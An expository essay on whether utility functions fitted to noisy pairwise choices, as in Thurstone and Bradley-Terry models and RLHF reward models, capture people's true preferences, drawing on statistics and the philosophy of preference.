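# Whether Utility Functions Learned from Noisy Binary Choices Reflect True Human Preferences

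## How a utility function is learned from binary choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists cannot observe this function, so they often infer it from behaviour. A common method is to show a person two options at a time and record which one they pick. Each pick is called a binary choice, or pairwise comparison. A statistical model then turns many binary choices into one number for each option, called its learned utility.

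The method is about a century old. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to wine tasting, university rankings, font selection and the assessment of schoolwork, and AI developers now use the method to train language models on human judgments. It is harder to tell whether the resulting numbers show what people truly prefer, because people contradict themselves, and a model that turns contradictory choices into consistent numbers has to assume some explanation for the contradictions.

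### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Asking people to score each option might seem simpler than inferring utilities from their choices. Someone who scores one option at 80 and another at 60 has indicated which is better and by how much, while a binary choice indicates only which is better. Sorting the scores also gives the comparisons between options, without further questions.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning them either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons and found that the direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all seven tasks. The error rate for distances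 between cities was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted scores; for the areas of circles, it was 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster in every task, with a median time of 84 seconds for the city task, against 305 seconds for estimating. Evidently people do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

The advantage was smaller in the tasks that most resemble preference. Two of the seven tasks, rating taglines for a product and rating the relevance of image search results, had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreement as error. The error rates were 29% against 31% for the taglines and 22% against 27% for the search results.

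Another weakness of scores is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65 on the same task. The share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because a generous judge is generous to both items in a pair. Rankings from comparisons were also closer to the group's consensus. Their rank correlation with it (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) was between 0.78 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings from scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports faster work and better agreement when people compare captions than when they rate them.

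Comparisons are still not always the better choice, because each one carries so little information. Shah and colleagues concluded that they work better when the error per judgment is low enough. They advise checking this with a small pilot on questions with known answers, but researchers who study preferences have no such questions.

### Why the same person picks differently

A person offered the same pair of options twice may choose differently the second time. Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) describes the share of such reversals as substantial, whether the two trials are minutes or days apart.

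In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone based a theory of measurement on the variability of people's judgments. He considered an observer who judges which of two handwriting specimens is better. The observer's impression of each specimen's excellence fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the most common impression defines the specimen's place on the scale. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment, so when two specimens are close together on the scale, the observer sometimes picks the weaker one. Thurstone declined to say whether the underlying process was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", because the mathematics did not depend on it.

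The modern name for this idea is a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility, u(A) or u(B), and at the moment of choice a random disturbance, e(A) or e(B), shifts it up or down. The person picks A if

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B),

which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The probability of picking A therefore depends on the gap between the two utilities and on how the difference between the disturbances varies.

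Thurstone gave the disturbances a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose they are independent of each other and each has standard deviation σ. The difference between them is then Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2, and so

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1, two options of equal utility split the picks evenly, a gap of 1 gives A 76% of them, and a gap of 3 gives A about 98%.

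This is the simplest of five cases in Thurstone's paper. The full law allows some options to produce more variable impressions than others, and it allows the two disturbances in a pair to be correlated, as when a judge in a tolerant mood thinks better of both specimens. Thurstone recommended the simplest case only for "rather coarse scaling", yet it became one of the most widely used models of comparison.

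The other standard model replaces the Gaussian with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. Hamilton and colleagues recount a justification that Thompson and Singh offered in 1967. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it tends towards a Gaussian; if it is the strongest of them, it typically tends towards a Gumbel. With Gumbel noise the chance that option A's momentary utility falls below x is exp(−a·exp(−x)), where a = exp(u(A)), and the same holds for B with b = exp(u(B)). Multiplying the density for A by the chance that B falls below it, and integrating over all x, gives a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a yields the Bradley–Terry model:

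P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Equivalently, the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of picking A to the probability of picking B, equal u(A) − u(B). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the model in the 1920s, in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Both models make a strong simplification. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) separates several reasons why choices depart from a single consistent utility function. A person may be unable to tell two close options apart, or may hold two or more conflicting utilities, such as wanting a meal to be both healthy and rich. A basic random utility model combines all of these in its disturbance term and treats them as random noise that favours neither option and averages out over many choices.

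### Fitting the numbers

Once the model is in place, fitting it means finding the utilities under which the recorded choices are most probable. The usual measure is the log-loss. For each choice, take the probability that the model gives to the option the person actually picked, and take the negative logarithm of it. In the Bradley–Terry model this comes to

loss = log(1 + exp(−(u(picked) − u(rejected)))).

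A computer adds up the loss over all choices and adjusts the utilities until the total stops falling.

Suppose a person chooses between each pair of three options, A, B and C, 100 times. The person picks A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 88 times.

| Pair | Picks in 100 | Log-odds | Bradley–Terry prediction with utilities 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73 | log(73/27) = 0.99 | 73.1 |
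| B over C | 73 | log(73/27) = 0.99 | 73.1 |
| A over C | 88 | log(88/12) = 1.99 | 88.1 |

If we set C's utility to 0, the second row puts B at about 1, and the first row puts A about 1 higher, at about 2. The third row, which we didn't use to get these values, also puts A at about 2. If C had usually beaten A instead, the preferences would have formed a loop, and no three numbers could have fit all three rows.

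Minimizing the log-loss gives the same answer. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give an average loss of 0.511 per choice. Setting all three utilities to zero, which predicts a coin toss every time, gives 0.693. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 put the options in the right order but give 0.611, because they imply that the person should almost never pick C over A, which happened 12 times. The frequency of the apparent mistakes therefore determines the gaps between the utilities. The exact minimum is at 1.99, 1.00 and 0. With 100 choices per pair, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.19, and halving that error takes four times as many choices.

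Assuming Gaussian noise would have changed the results little. Thurstone's formula, applied to the first two rows, gives gaps of 0.87 and predicts that A beats C 89 times in 100, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88. A hundred choices are too few to distinguish these predictions. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, so Bradley–Terry is popular in good part because its algebra is convenient.

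Different patterns of choices can produce the same learned utilities. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had, here 161 for A, 100 for B and 39 for C. For a given set of comparisons, the fit depends only on these totals. A second person might pick A over B every time, B over C every time, and A over C only 61 times. The totals would be the same, so the learned utilities would again be 2, 1 and 0, even though they describe this person's choices badly. The utilities alone therefore don't show how well the model fits.

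### What the choices cannot fix

Add 100 to every utility in the example, so that A, B and C stand at 102, 101 and 100. Each predicted probability depends only on a difference, and

(u(A) + 100) − (u(B) + 100) = u(A) − u(B),

so every prediction stays the same, and so does the loss. No quantity of binary choices can determine where zero lies. Researchers settle it by convention, setting one option to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero, and a learned utility of 0 or −3 therefore does not mean that the person finds the option worthless or unpleasant. The unit is conventional as well. Thurstone used the spread of the disturbance as the unit, which ties the size of a utility gap to how consistently the person chooses.

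A related problem arises when some options are never compared. Suppose the same person also compares D with E and picks D 73 times in 100, but never compares either of them with A, B or C. Utilities of 1 for D and 0 for E fit these choices, and so do 101 and 100. The first pair puts D level with B and the second puts it far above A, B and C, but the loss is the same. To put all the options on one scale, a chain of comparisons has to link them. Statisticians represent the options as points in a comparison graph, with a line between any two that someone has compared, and this graph must be connected. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), for a fixed set of options, a connected graph is enough for the estimates to converge on the true values as the number of comparisons along every line grows. This holds only if people choose as the model describes.

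With a limited number of choices, a link alone may not give finite utility estimates. If the person compares C with D 100 times and picks C every time, the loss keeps falling as the estimated gap between them grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition for finite estimates, which goes back to Ford in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once. A perfectly consistent person's choices never meet this condition, so they reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them.

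### Reward models

The same loss is now standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt and two answers to it, and mark the better one. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. They then adjust the network to reduce

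loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry log-loss from the example, with a network's score in place of the utility. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, 1.31. The trained network is called a reward model.

In the example, each option had its own utility and 200 choices to estimate it from. A reward model, however, has to score answers that nobody has compared, and it can do so only because its network gives similar texts similar scores. Annotators also only compare answers to the same prompt. By the argument about D and E, their choices alone cannot place answers to different prompts on one scale, so any common scale the scores have comes from the network.

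The choices used to train these models are also noisy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects differences of taste rather than lapses of attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgments under particular instructions and time pressure.

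### A test with a known answer

A toy experiment tested whether the method recovers a known order. An experimenter put a list of items in a fixed order, generated binary choices from that order, and trained a small neural network on the choices with the same log-loss. When every choice followed the order, the network reproduced it, with the loss close to zero after about 20,000 training steps. The network also gave the items almost evenly spaced utilities. That spacing must have come from the training procedure, because error-free choices contain no information about how far apart the utilities are.

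The experimenter then made 10% of the choices random. The network still recovered the correct order, because the random choices favoured no item and cancelled out over many comparisons. In a last variation, some of the choices formed a loop, which no utility function can reproduce. The network found an approximate version of the order and gave the items in the loop similar utilities. The experimenter took this as a sign that those items were hard to tell apart and so probably similar in value. Other interpretations are possible, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer this one.

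*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) proves that a researcher can recover a person's utility function from enough noisy binary choices without knowing the shape of the noise. The proof covers choices between uncertain monetary payoffs and assumes that people prefer an option that pays more in every circumstance. It also requires the person to be more likely to choose the preferred option in each pair than the other one, by at least some fixed margin.

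A learned utility function can predict a person's choices well and still be far from the person's true utility function. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) examines utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features. If a person makes no errors and the pairs are drawn at random, a manageable number of choices is enough to predict which of two new options the person prefers. But for many ways of drawing the pairs, the learned weights can stay far from the true ones unless the researcher makes further assumptions or selects the pairs to ask about.

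In the toy experiment, the experimenter wrote down the true order first and generated the choices from it, so the condition that Chambers and colleagues require held by design. It was then easy to compare the learned order with the true one. For a person, there is no record of the true order to compare against. Someone who prefers A but for some reason picks B 60% of the time produces the same data as someone who mildly prefers B, and a model trained only on the choices will assign both the same utilities.

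## Deciding what counts as a true preference

Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1930s about whether a preference is more than a tendency to choose one option over another. If it isn't, a person who picks B over A most of the time can't prefer A. Their answers lead to different targets for a learned utility function: what a person will pick in the future, how they rank the options in their own mind, or what they would pick after careful thought. Utilities that match one target may not match another. The target preference is the one a researcher wants the utilities to match.

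Suppose an annotator compares pairs of answers written by a language model, each pair containing a long and a short answer to the same question. She picks the long answer 70% of the time when she is in a hurry and 30% of the time when she reads both answers through. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model with "long" and "short" as the two options, the long answer's utility is log(70/30) = 0.85 higher than the short answer's when we use the hurried picks, and 0.85 lower when we use the careful ones. If four-fifths of the data come from hurried sessions, she picks the long answer 62% of the time overall, and its fitted utility is 0.49 higher than the short answer's.

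Her hurried picks differ from her careful judgment in a consistent direction, so averaging over more of them does not remove the difference. This is a systematic error if the target is her careful judgment, but it is not an error at all if the target is what she will click on when she is busy.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics by deriving the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone. He did so because, as Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, economists then widely thought utility could not be measured. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 by adding further restrictions on choice. Anyone whose choices satisfy these restrictions behaves as if maximizing some utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite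 set of choices. Economists now estimate utilities from observed choices and use them to predict unobserved ones, as developers do with reward models.

This work led to a behaviourist account of preference, which holds that preferring A to B is simply picking A when both are available, or being disposed to. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in 2008 against economists who wanted to use evidence from psychology and neuroscience. They argued that if a new theory based on such evidence predicts different choices from the existing theory, choices can test it, and if it predicts the same choices, it adds nothing.

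Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviourist account without denying that people have desires. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and psychologists disagree about the details. A theory that describes only the pattern of choice covers all these cases, and researchers have applied it successfully even to rats and pigeons. Thoma's main example is a person who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before an important meeting, when coffee would make her nervous. Her choices look inconsistent until we describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee on an ordinary morning" and "coffee before a meeting". Thoma doubts that a sleepy person reaching for coffee has any mental attitude towards options this detailed, but her choices are still consistent when described this way.

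We can redescribe the annotator's options in the same way, treating a skimmed long answer and a carefully read long answer as two different options. Her picks then no longer conflict. However, she never chooses between a skimmed answer and a carefully read one, so the comparison graph splits into two unconnected parts and the utilities are on two separate scales. Redescription also needs a limit, because if every pick gets its own description, no two picks can conflict and we can't use the utilities to predict the next one.

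For a behaviourist, learned utilities succeed if they predict choices that the researcher did not use to fit them, under the conditions of interest. On this view, there is little more to ask about whether they reflect what the annotator truly prefers. But the behaviourist then has no basis for calling a choice mistaken. If some fault made a person always pick the option they liked least, their choices would be perfectly consistent, and a utility function would fit them perfectly while ranking the options in reverse order of how much the person liked them.

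One of the two standard objections Beck sets out concerns belief. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. If we infer that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, we'll probably mispredict what Sam eats next. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that the researcher only needs to describe the options as the chooser sees them. Sam chose what looked like avocado cream, and the preference is still nothing but the choice. This answers the objection, but the data must then include what the chooser believed about the options. A hurried annotator may have picked the answer that looked more complete, and a record of her picks doesn't include how the answers looked to her.

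The other objection is that if preferring the short answer just means picking it, the preference can't explain why someone picked it. Economists do use preferences to explain choices, and Beck argues that they can do so without a detailed psychology. A functionalist identifies a preference as whatever state combines with beliefs to produce choices. This makes the preference a cause of the choice but leaves open how that state works, as Thoma wants.

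### Preference as a ranking in the mind

In the best-known mentalist account, by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) set out his definition in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. The ranking is subjective because it is hers, and total because it covers every consideration she finds relevant, including moral commitments. It need not be wise or well informed.

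A person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so a choice can fail to reflect what she prefers. Perhaps the annotator has always ranked answers by how well they deal with the question. In a hurry, she assumed that the long one did this better, then read both and found that it didn't. Her beliefs about the answers changed, but not what she valued in them. On this account, the learned utilities succeed if they match her own evaluation of the answers. Her choices are evidence of that evaluation, but so are what she noticed, what she assumed and what she says about her reasons.

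Thoma objects that people seldom form rankings of this kind. They consider a few features and stop, and when researchers ask for preferences over anything but very broadly described options, people typically construct them while answering. The hurried annotator likewise hasn't considered everything that bears on the two answers, so by Hausman's definition she may not have a preference yet. Thoma (2023) points out in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman has accepted that the consistency conditions of decision theory are idealizations. An idealization can still be close enough for a shopper choosing among three familiar cars, but this is less obvious for an annotator comparing two unfamiliar pages of text.

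In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) argues that the mentalist interpretation of the theory is better for describing people, but that the behaviourist one is indispensable for normative uses. Someone who wants to know what the annotator prefers has a descriptive purpose, and to that extent should side with Hausman.

Using mentalism alone, we can say that a pick failed to express a ranking, but not that the ranking itself was wrong. If the hurried annotator sincerely ranked the long answer higher, given what she had noticed, then she preferred it at the time and later changed her mind. To treat the later ranking as the true one, we need a further standard.

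### What a person would choose without error

Many economists judge true preferences by the choices a person would make under better conditions. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguish revealed preferences, which rationalize what people do, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in their work on "nudges", describe the better conditions as full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, learned utilities succeed if they match the choices the annotator would make under those conditions. Researchers can't observe those choices, so they have to reconstruct them from imperfect ones. Infante and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Hausman, call this preference purification.

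Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a procedure that stays close to actual choices. They describe each choice by the options on offer and its ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that the researcher regards as irrelevant to which option is better. The researcher ranks A above B only if the person's choices favour A under all ancillary conditions. If the choices conflict, the researcher may discard those made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to take in or act on information, then repeat the comparison with the remaining choices.

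If we count time pressure as an ancillary condition, the annotator's picks conflict and yield no ranking. If we then discard the hurried picks because she had no time to read, the short answer leads by 0.85. Discarding them also removes four-fifths of the data, which more than doubles the standard error.

Another approach is to keep all the choices and correct them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The physician fits a model that allows for known distortions, such as a tendency to misweight probabilities, then sets the distortions to zero and uses what remains to choose. For the annotator, we could estimate that hurry adds 1.69 to the long answer's advantage (0.85 + 0.85, each rounded) and subtract that amount from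 the hurried picks. But this assumes that the careful picks are right. If we assumed instead that the hurried picks were right, we would conclude by the same arithmetic that reading biases her against long answers by 1.69.

Most of us would trust her careful choices. That is reasonable here because she can hardly judge an answer she hasn't read, but in many other conditions we have no such reason.

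### The "inner rational agent" objection

In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with the mug or the money, yet the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but as Infante and colleagues observe, we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

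They contrast this with energy tariffs. When suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because price ranks the tariffs independently of the customer's state of mind, and no such ranking exists for a mug.

Purification therefore assumes that each person has an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by ordinary psychology. This agent is supposed to reason without error and to have complete preferences that do not shift with the context. Economists who purify preferences have not explained how it thinks. Infante and colleagues doubt that it exists, and they make their case with the example of an imaginary customer in a cafeteria.

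Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but neither economics nor the theory of rational choice supplies a formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he still feels drawn to whichever food is displayed more prominently, and taking it violates no principle of good reasoning. His choices then depend on the display, as Joe's do, even though he has made no error to correct.

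Joe is not simply indifferent, because he would pay a small premium for whichever food is more prominent, and an indifferent person would not pay extra for either. If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by inventing a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary invention by an imaginary being should count as what Joe really wants.

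The annotator's case involves both problems. If the long answer includes a false statement that she missed when skimming, reading the answer in full corrects her mistake, much as a clear price list would correct the energy customer's. But her reasons may not settle whether a fuller explanation is worth an extra page of reading, and she may then choose whichever answer appears first on the screen. A utility function cannot represent this gap in her preferences, because it assigns each answer a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

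Hausman answered the objection in *On the Econ within* (2016). He distinguishes and questions three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier rather than satisfy them. Bernheim considers the inner agent unnecessary. His criterion is to respect choice directly, without making unverifiable assumptions about objectives hidden behind it. In work on anti-paternalist welfare economics, Thoma (2021) accepts much of the attack on latent preferences but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can survive it if economists rethink its normative foundations. The dispute is hard to settle partly because, according to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), economists do not agree on what purified preferences are supposed to be.

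Bernheim's reply seems to me the most useful for a researcher with binary choices, but it may not produce a utility function, because it leaves options unranked where acceptable choices conflict. Someone must also decide which conditions impair judgment, and they can't determine that from the choices. Time pressure is an easy case, but order effects are harder. If the annotator favours whichever answer appears first, neither order impairs her judgment more than the other, so we have no grounds for discarding the choices she made under either one.

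### Preferences that people build when asked

Psychologists have given a more radical reason why purification might fail, which is that people often have no ranking to recover. Instead, they put a preference together when asked to choose, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and apply it to the data that developers use to train reward models.

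Some of the best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. People chose A over B directly but gave B the higher number on a scale. If both answers had come from one stored ranking, they should have agreed. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions carry the same information. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that a person holds many considerations about an issue, some favoring each side, and answers from whichever ones come to mind at the time.

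Zaller's idea would explain every number in the annotator's case. Suppose she decides on whichever consideration occurs to her first. "It covers everything" favours the long answer, and "it gets to the point" favours the short one. Length is visible at a glance, so "it covers everything" occurs to her first 70% of the time when she is in a hurry, and 30% of the time after she has read the answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model will again give gaps of 0.85 in opposite directions, although she never had a ranking of the two answers. In Thurstone's theory, impressions fluctuate around a fixed point on the scale, but here that point depends partly on how she is asked.

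A person may also have nothing from which to construct a preference. In 1964 Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions were only weakly correlated over time, and concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Survey researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as a response changes the results dramatically. A binary choice without that option forces people to pick an answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some annotation data also contains non-attitudes, including the scores of an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

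Random utility models treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences as points on a spectrum. A non-attitude is no evidence of a person's values, while a constructed preference is some evidence of which considerations matter to them. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a random utility model can reasonably record a weak preference for A, but it can't distinguish that person from one who has no preference and is responding to the wording or the order of the answers.

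On this account, success cannot mean matching a ranking that existed before the question was asked. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for signs that a preference is genuine: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, predicts behaviour and fits with the person's related attitudes. For the annotator, we might establish at most that she favours the short answer after reading both, however we phrase the question. Researchers can check this claim, though it is narrower than "she prefers short answers".

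Even this test can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can choose with perfect consistency while the researcher misunderstands what both are judging.

Not all preferences are improvised. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect annotators to have stable ones when one answer is clearly better than another. A constructed preference is also not necessarily a bad one. The statistician Leonard Savage once considered two pairs of gambles. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences violated his own theory of rational choice.

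Savage then rewrote the gambles as prizes on a hundred lottery tickets. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only tickets 1 to 11 mattered, and for those the two pairs were identical. He decided that he ought to choose the same way in both, and reversed his second preference. The theory required him to change one of the two preferences, but he had to consult his own taste to decide which. His choices before and after would look the same whether he had discovered a preference that had been there all along or made a new one. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, take a cautious position that suits such cases. They say that one can view the "true" utility function as a theoretical construct, and perhaps as only an approximate representation of a person's preferences.

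### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Even a correctly measured annotator preference may still be the wrong target for an AI system. Hausman denies that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is what makes their life go well. He sees preferences as at best evidence about well-being, and good evidence only when people are choosing for their own benefit and know what they are doing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should instead align AI systems with standards appropriate to the systems' social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

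Suppose an annotator carefully reads two answers about a medicine and prefers the shorter one because it leaves out an alarming paragraph about side effects. She may hold that preference firmly and make the same choice next month, but a good pharmacist would still tell her about the side effects.

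## Checking whether one utility function can describe the choices

Choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model badly can yield the same utilities as choices that fit it well. So before comparing learned utilities with a target preference, a researcher should compare them with the choices they came from. The researcher can do this without knowing what the person truly prefers.

### Adding the log-odds around a loop

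In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of picking A over B equal u(A) − u(B). If we go round a loop, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

If the model is right, the log-odds therefore sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, also proves the converse: if a chain of comparisons links all the options and every loop sums to zero, some set of utilities reproduces every choice probability exactly. With one option's utility set to zero, the utility of any other option is the sum of the log-odds along a chain from that option to the zero-utility option. Every such chain gives the same sum because the loops sum to zero.

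For the person in the first example, the log-odds were 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 1.99 for A over C. To go around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, we add the first two and subtract the third, which gives zero apart from rounding. If another person picks A over B 90 times, B over C 90 times and A over C 71 times, the log-odds are 2.20, 2.20 and 0.90, and the sum around the loop is 3.50. With 100 choices per pair, this sum has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance does not plausibly explain a sum this far from zero.

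The second person's choices still have a clear order, since most picks favour A over B, B over C and A over C. But 90 picks out of 100 imply a utility gap of 2.20 between A and B, and the same gap between B and C, so A should beat C 99 times in 100 rather than 71. The win totals are the same as the first person's, so the fitted utilities are again about 2, 1 and 0. They predict 73 picks for A over B, 73 for B over C and 88 for A over C, instead of the actual 90, 90 and 71.

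A small departure from zero may only mean that the noise isn't logistic. If the noise in the first example were Gaussian, the log-odds would sum to −0.10, and a researcher would need several thousand choices per pair to detect that difference. Gaussian noise can't explain a sum of 3.50.

The test also needs comparisons that form loops, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Without the comparison of C with A, some set of utilities will fit any pattern of choices. When the comparisons link all the options, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of options, plus one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each answer with only one other, and only once. The data for training reward models therefore often contain no loops.

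When the data consist of chosen and rejected answers, how developers produced those answers can suggest whether one utility function describes the choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if a developer draws the chosen and rejected answers independently from two separate pools, a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly. An answer's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the chosen pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. If the developer instead makes each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit. This dependence is only a warning sign, because the model can also fit some data without independence.

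Choices can pass the test even when the fitted utilities don't match the target preference. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the person likes B's format, which adds 1.5 to B's log-odds in every comparison. The log-odds become −0.5 for A over B, 2.5 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Around the loop, −0.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 0, so the choices pass. The fitted utilities reproduce them perfectly but put B above A. Xing notes that a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats has this effect.

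### What the fit returns when the test fails

When no utilities can reproduce the choices, minimizing the log-loss still produces an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it is the closest Bradley–Terry description of the choices, if we measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a pair in which the person picks A with probability p and the model predicts q, this is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

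The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra log-loss from predicting q when the true probability is p, and is zero only when the two are equal. The fit minimizes the average divergence over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often people compared it.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation, using two sets of choices with the same best-fitting utilities. A Bradley–Terry model could reproduce the first set but not the second. A small neural network trained on 131,072 comparisons from either set came close to those utilities. Its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, compared with 6.9 and 10.2 points when it was trained on only 128 comparisons. More comparisons bring the fit closer to the best a Bradley–Terry model can achieve, but for the second set some error remains however many are collected.

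The utility function that best fits the choices can put two options in the wrong order even when most picks in every pair are right. In an example of Xing's, the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a person compares each pair equally often. The log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. Xing supposes that the log-odds are uneven because people notice B's advantage over C more readily than the other differences. The best-fitting function ranks B above A, although the person picks A over B more often than not.

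The log-odds around the loop sum to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no utilities fit exactly. To find the closest ones, set u(C) = 0 and call the other two utilities x for A and y for B. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When the gaps are small, the probability of a pick is about one half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so we can match sums of log-odds instead of sums of wins. The predicted log-odds for A are x − y against B and x against C, and together they must equal e + e. Those for B are y − x and y, and must equal −e + 5e. This gives

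2x − y = 2e,
2y − x = 4e,

and the solution is x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3. The fit ranks B above A, although the person picks A over B more often than not.

The reason is easier to see with e = 0.4. Out of 100 choices per pair, A beats B about 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. That gives A 120 wins and B 128. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the option with more wins always gets the higher utility, so B's utility is 1.10 and A's is 0.99. B ranks higher because it beats C so often, even though A beats both of the others.

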